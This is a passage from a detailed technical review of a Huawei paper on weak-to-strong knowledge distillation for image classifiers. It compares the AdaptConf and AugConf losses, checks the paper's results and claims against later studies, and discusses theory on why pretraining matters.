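with $p$ and $q$ still measured at temperature 1. This can never exceed one half. For the confident student in the example, $b$ is practically zero at $T = 0.1$, then 0.125 at $T = 1$, 0.38 at $T = 4$ and 0.44 at $T = 8$. Where the models agree, it does not move at all. AdaptConf's smaller fluctuations may therefore come partly from a weight that has less room to vary. This is still a practical advantage, since a user who picks a poor temperature cannot push the student into learning mainly from itself. But a test of AugConf with $a$ between 0 and 0.5 would have been a fairer comparison.

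AdaptConf still requires choosing a temperature, $T$. As $T$ rises, $b$ approaches one half for every image, and the loss approaches AugConf with $a = 0.5$ at the same temperature. The few-shot experiments used a distillation temperature of 10, outside the range the group tested for robustness. At that temperature, the example's weight is 0.45, so little adaptation remains.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) also criticises OpenAI's loss for needing careful adjustment of the warm-up, and proposes a loss that adapts to the teacher's confidence instead. When the teacher is unsure of a label, this loss brings in reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of prediction and target. The user must still decide what percentage of examples count as low-confidence.

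### Other ways to use the student's confidence

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried a target that varies from example to example. They multiplied the two models' probabilities for each class and rescaled the products to sum to 1. For the confident student above, this gives cat 0.72, dog 0.21 and other 0.07. The more confident model has more influence on the result, which is close to what the Huawei group set out to achieve. In preliminary experiments on two language tasks, training with this target beat ordinary training on weak labels but did worse than the main confidence loss.

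Confidence is also an imperfect guide to correctness. Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when the teacher was right around 60% of the time, but no longer helped once its accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Most of the Huawei paper's CIFAR-100 teachers are in the higher range.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, addressed this by training the strong language model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This follows the Huawei rationale more directly than the printed $b$ does, but it requires ground-truth labels from another dataset to train the predictor, and it works only if the predictor generalizes to the new task.

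AugConf and AdaptConf avoid that requirement, but both compare teacher and student class by class, so the two models must have the same set of classes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) used both losses as baselines for image classification but left them out of its experiments on aligning text generation, because the outputs of the weak and strong models did not correspond.

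## What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues tested AdaptConf on five kinds of image classification task:

- **CIFAR-100.** Eleven teacher-student pairs, with every student starting from random weights. In six pairs the two networks belong to the same family, and in five they have different designs.
- **ImageNet.** Two pairs, again with students starting from random weights.
- **Transfer learning.** The pretrained ViT-B, fine-tuned either on ImageNet or on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species.
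- **Few-shot learning.** Networks sort miniImageNet pictures into five classes after seeing one or five labelled examples of each.
- **Noisy labels.** CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20% of the training labels replaced at random, or 40% switched to a similar class, such as truck to automobile.

All five use combined training, in which the student learns from both the teacher's predictions and the dataset's labels. The group also ran teacher-only training for the five CIFAR-100 pairs with different designs and for both transfer tasks.

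### Combined training

The table shows selected results as top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the model ranks the correct class first. The iNaturalist teacher's accuracy is inferred from the paper's reported gains.

| Test | Teacher | Student alone | Plain distillation | AugConf | AdaptConf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 to ResNet-50 | 66.85 | 80.43 | 78.64 | 80.75 | 80.98 |
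| ImageNet, ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 69.75 | 73.47 | 73.68 | 73.80 | 74.16 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-V1 to ResNet-50 | 71.57 | 76.22 | 76.52 | 76.64 | 76.94 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ViT-B | 80.36 | 83.53 | 83.62 | 83.70 | 83.86 |
| iNaturalist, weak teacher to ViT-B | 67.42 | 75.28 | 75.60 | 75.90 | 76.03 |

With AdaptConf, the student beat the same network trained without a teacher in all of these tests. The gains ranged from 0.55 to 2.06 points across the eleven CIFAR-100 pairs. On ImageNet, they were about 0.7 points for the students that started from random weights and 0.33 for the ViT-B.

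A weak teacher might help here only by softening labels that were already correct, as Yuan and colleagues argued in 2020. The ImageNet runs are some evidence against this, because the students still improved even though their training recipe already included label smoothing. The CIFAR-100 recipe lists no label smoothing, so softer labels could still explain most of the paper's results.

The most informative pair is the one with the widest gap, in which MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, teaches a ResNet-50 that is more than 13 points more accurate. Plain distillation lowered the student's accuracy from 80.43% to 78.64%, and the other four established distillation methods also lowered it. Only AugConf and AdaptConf improved it. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because both losses include the student's own predictions, which can offset a poor teacher's bias. But AugConf also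 puts less weight on the teacher's label, and that alone might prevent some of the drop in accuracy. Running plain distillation with a smaller teacher weight would have separated the two explanations, but Guo and colleagues report no such run.

The few-shot gains were similar in size. A ResNet-18 teacher raised a ResNet-36 student from 60.91% to 62.29% with one example per class, and from 79.01% to 79.96% with five. On noisy CIFAR-100, the student gained 0.81 points when the wrong labels were similar classes and 0.44 when they were random. On noisy CIFAR-10, its top-1 accuracy stayed at the baselines of 93.69% and 96.13%, while the other methods lowered it. Both figures are averages of three runs, so an exact match to two decimal places is odd, and the paper doesn't comment on it.

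### Teacher-only training

The students beat their teachers in all seven pairs, even without ground-truth labels. The pretrained ViT-B reached 82.51% on ImageNet, about two points above its ResNet-50 teacher and one point below its ceiling of 83.53%.

Guo and colleagues do not report PGR. We calculated the values in brackets, using the student trained on ground-truth labels as the strong ceiling. For AdaptConf on ImageNet, PGR is (82.51 − 80.36) / (83.53 − 80.36), or 68%.

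| Test | Teacher | Ceiling | Plain distillation | AugConf | AdaptConf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 80.36 | 83.53 | 82.32 (62%) | 82.38 (64%) | 82.51 (68%) |
| iNaturalist, ViT-B | 67.42 | 75.28 | 71.57 (53%) | 71.73 (55%) | 71.99 (58%) |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 to ResNet-50 | 66.85 | 80.43 | 73.32 (48%) | 74.48 (56%) | 74.67 (58%) |

Plain distillation accounts for most of the recovery, and AdaptConf adds 5 to 10 percentage points of PGR. In the other four CIFAR-100 pairs, where the gaps are smaller, AdaptConf recovered 72% to 89%. Methods that train the student to copy something other than the teacher's final prediction did much worse. On ImageNet, FitNet, which copies intermediate features, and RKD, which copies how the teacher relates images to one another, each recovered only about 20%.

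The 68% does not show that Huawei's method works better than OpenAI's, whose larger DINO student recovered 42% on ImageNet, because the two experiments were set up differently. OpenAI's teacher, AlexNet, labelled held-out images, whereas Huawei's teachers may have labelled images they had trained on, where they would be more accurate. OpenAI's student learned a linear classifier from 40,000 images, while Huawei's ViT-B adjusted all its weights using the ImageNet training set of 1.28 million. The gap that PGR divides by was 18 points for OpenAI and 3.17 for Huawei, so a change of 0.1 points in the student's accuracy moves Huawei's PGR by about three percentage points. The CIFAR-100 students also had no pretraining.

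### The abstract's two claims

According to the paper's abstract, the approach beats "fine-tuning strong models with whole datasets". This is true only when the student also has the whole dataset's labels. Students that learned only from the weak teacher all finished below the same network trained on ground truth, by 0.54 to 5.76 points. The results show that adding a weak teacher to the full set of correct labels can help a little. The teacher-only results are more relevant to a supervisor who has no correct labels to give.

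The paper also claims that the approach exceeds the benchmarks set by "strong-to-strong generalization", which elsewhere in the paper means distillation between networks of equal size. No table uses that label, and none compares a weak teacher with one as strong as the student on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The group may have meant that AdaptConf beats distillation methods designed for strong teachers. The tables mostly support that, but every method in those comparisons has the same weak teacher, so they can't show that weak teachers are better than strong ones.

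The few-shot experiments come closest to a direct test. In these, a network first learns ordinary classification and then practises on many small five-class tasks, a stage called meta-learning. Guo and colleagues used teachers from both stages to train a ResNet-36, which scored 65.08% when trained without a teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student with plain distillation | Student with AdaptConf |
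| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-12, first stage | 59.20 | 63.43 | 65.38 |
| ResNet-18, first stage | 60.63 | 65.04 | 65.74 |
| ResNet-12, after meta-learning | 65.26 | 66.08 | 66.08 |
| ResNet-18, after meta-learning | 66.51 | 65.93 | 65.95 |

The last two teachers are smaller than the student but more accurate, and they produced the better students. This is the opposite of what the abstract claims, although the differences between the AdaptConf students are under a point. AdaptConf lost its advantage over plain distillation when these two teachers were used.

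The group's earlier distillation work doesn't support the claim either. In *VanillaKD*, strong teachers raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 0.75 and 1.09 points after 300 passes through the data. The weak MobileNet-V1 raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.72 points. The training recipes differ too much for a precise comparison, but these results don't suggest that the weak teacher did better.

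### Whether AdaptConf improves on OpenAI's loss

AdaptConf's lead over AugConf is small, averaging about 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 in both combined and teacher-only training. For the ViT-B on ImageNet with combined training, the lead is 0.16 points, or 80 of the 50,000 validation images.

The CIFAR-100, few-shot and noisy-label results are averages of three trials, and the paper gives no standard deviations. It does not give the number of trials for ImageNet or iNaturalist. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.16 points, so a lead of 0.3 points in a single comparison would be weak evidence.

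AdaptConf beat AugConf in all 34 top-1 comparisons in the paper's tables. Chance alone would almost never produce that result, even given that many of the comparisons share a teacher or a student. The lead could still come from how the group set up the two losses. If AugConf ran without OpenAI's warm-up, as its printed equation suggests, it would be at a disadvantage in every comparison.

The paper also has two small errors that don't affect its conclusions. It prints AugConf's gain as 4.37 points when ShuffleNet-V2 teaches a ResNet-32×4 without ground truth, but its own accuracies give 4.60. The text describes the iNaturalist data as the 2018 edition, which fits the species count given there, but the table labels it 2019. Separately, the text overstates AugConf's record on same-family CIFAR-100 pairs, where DKD, an established method, narrowly beat it in two of six.

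Three later studies reran AdaptConf as a baseline, and all three trained students only on weak labels. The table shows their results, averaged across tasks when a study included several.

| Study and test | Teacher | Plain training on weak labels | OpenAI's loss | AdaptConf | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeon and colleagues, ImageNet | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| The CLIP study, DomainNet | 58.5 | 61.1 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 66.5 |
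| The CLIP study, OfficeHome | 58.8 | 71.5 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 79.2 |
| Lang and colleagues, text, GPT-2 teacher | 65.6 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 91.0 |
| Lang and colleagues, text, Qwen-1.8B teacher | 80.6 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 91.0 |

The ImageNet test by Jeon and colleagues is the most useful of these. They repeated OpenAI's AlexNet-to-DINO test using the officially released code for both losses, so the results don't depend on the printed formula. AdaptConf recovered 66% of a gap of nearly 20 points, compared with 61% for plain training, so it helped even in a stricter test than Huawei's own. But OpenAI's loss recovered 68%, and its lead of 0.38 points in accuracy is well above the standard deviations across ten runs, which were 0.04 for AdaptConf and 0.12 for OpenAI's loss.

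AdaptConf did better than OpenAI's loss on both image collections in the CLIP study. On Lang and colleagues' text tasks, the size of the gap between teacher and student seems to matter. With GPT-2 as the teacher, AdaptConf did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three tasks, and on one of them the student did worse than its teacher. With the stronger Qwen-1.8B as the teacher, it beat plain fine-tuning on two of the three. One possible reason is that the loss, as printed, sharpens labels when teacher and student agree. When the teacher is right only 65% of the time, more of those agreements will be shared mistakes.

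So AdaptConf often improves on plain training, but its consistent lead over OpenAI's loss did not carry over to other groups' experiments.

### Later work on vision models

*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-Based Classification* used a cleaner design than the Huawei paper. Its main dataset, DomainNet, has 345 categories in six visual styles, from photographs to quick drawings. A small vision network trained on one part of the data and labelled a separate part for CLIP. The study also proposed class prototype learning, which gives each class a vector that starts as CLIP's representation of "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Training on the weak labels adjusts only these vectors, and CLIP assigns each image to the class with the nearest vector.

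This method reached an average accuracy of 64.7% on DomainNet, against 61.1% for the best other method. By our calculation from the averages, it recovered 78% of the gap, compared with 28% for AdaptConf with a linear classifier. On infographics, the student reached 46.1%, although the teacher was right only 31.7% of the time. The loss is plain distillation, and the improvement comes from starting with what CLIP has already learned about each class name and limiting what the weak labels can change. The improvement is more than ten times the typical difference between AdaptConf and AugConf in the Huawei paper.

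On real photographs, where the teacher was already close to the ceiling, AdaptConf and the other baselines produced students slightly worse than the teacher. So even a strong pretrained student can lose accuracy when it trains on a weaker model's labels.

Weak supervision works much less well when the teacher labels unfamiliar images. Jeon and colleagues tested this with wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new time periods. On average, plain training recovered 1.8% of the gap, AdaptConf 2.4% and OpenAI's loss 2.8%. On the satellite images, all three methods produced students that did worse than their teacher. The study's own method, RAVEN, first trains the student only on images where several weak teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher. With three teachers, it recovered 16% of the gap. The Huawei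 paper's tests would not reveal the poor results on unfamiliar images because each test uses the same dataset for the teacher and student.

Dong and colleagues say ordinary weak-to-strong training fails on adversarial images because the training data contains none. Their method needs no ground-truth labels. It adjusts the weight of each part of the weak supervision and refines the supervision itself. The goal is to make a large vision-language model resistant to attacks on tasks it was not trained for. Guo and colleagues report no results on altered images.

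### Students that start from random weights

Most of the Huawei students had no pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that pretraining is what makes weak-to-strong generalization possible, at least for language models.

Yao and colleagues use a simple mathematical model in which an input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its correct label depends only on how far $x$ extends along one hidden direction $v_*$. The student has a direction $w$, which training must turn towards $v_*$. With random starting weights, the two directions are almost perpendicular, because the cosine of the angle between random directions is around $1/\sqrt{d}$. At $d = 10{,}000$ that is 0.01, an angle of more than 89 degrees. They show that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a student that starts almost perpendicular to $v_*$ learns essentially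 nothing, even from correct labels.

Pretraining starts the student along the direction in which the unlabelled data vary most. If that is close enough to $v_*$, weak labels can bring it closer. Writing $r$ for the distance between $w$ and $v_*$, the pull towards the correct answer satisfies

$$\text{pull} \ge \mu r^2 - \phi r$$

where $\mu$ describes how strongly the correct labels would attract the student and $\phi$ limits how far the teacher's errors can distort that attraction. The right-hand side is positive when $r$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$, so the student is sure to improve until it gets about that close, after which the teacher's bias can stop it. The starting point matters a great deal in this model. Teacher and student have the same mathematical form, so a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly could simply become a copy of its teacher.

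The proof guarantees this only for students that start within about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the function that turns the input into a label. In simulations, it held for students that started within around 50 degrees. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly released language models. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their teachers, and the ability to do so emerged later in pretraining.

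The theorem about random weights doesn't describe the Huawei experiments, because it assumes that the student sees each example once and limits the number of examples to a fixed multiple of $d$. The CIFAR-100 students went through their data 240 times and learned good features from scratch. Yao and colleagues accept that students without pretraining can sometimes beat their teachers, for instance through strong regularization or a more capable architecture, and the CIFAR-100 results are probably examples of this. Guo and colleagues did not report training the ViT-B from random weights on the same weak labels, which would show how much of its gain depends on pretraining.
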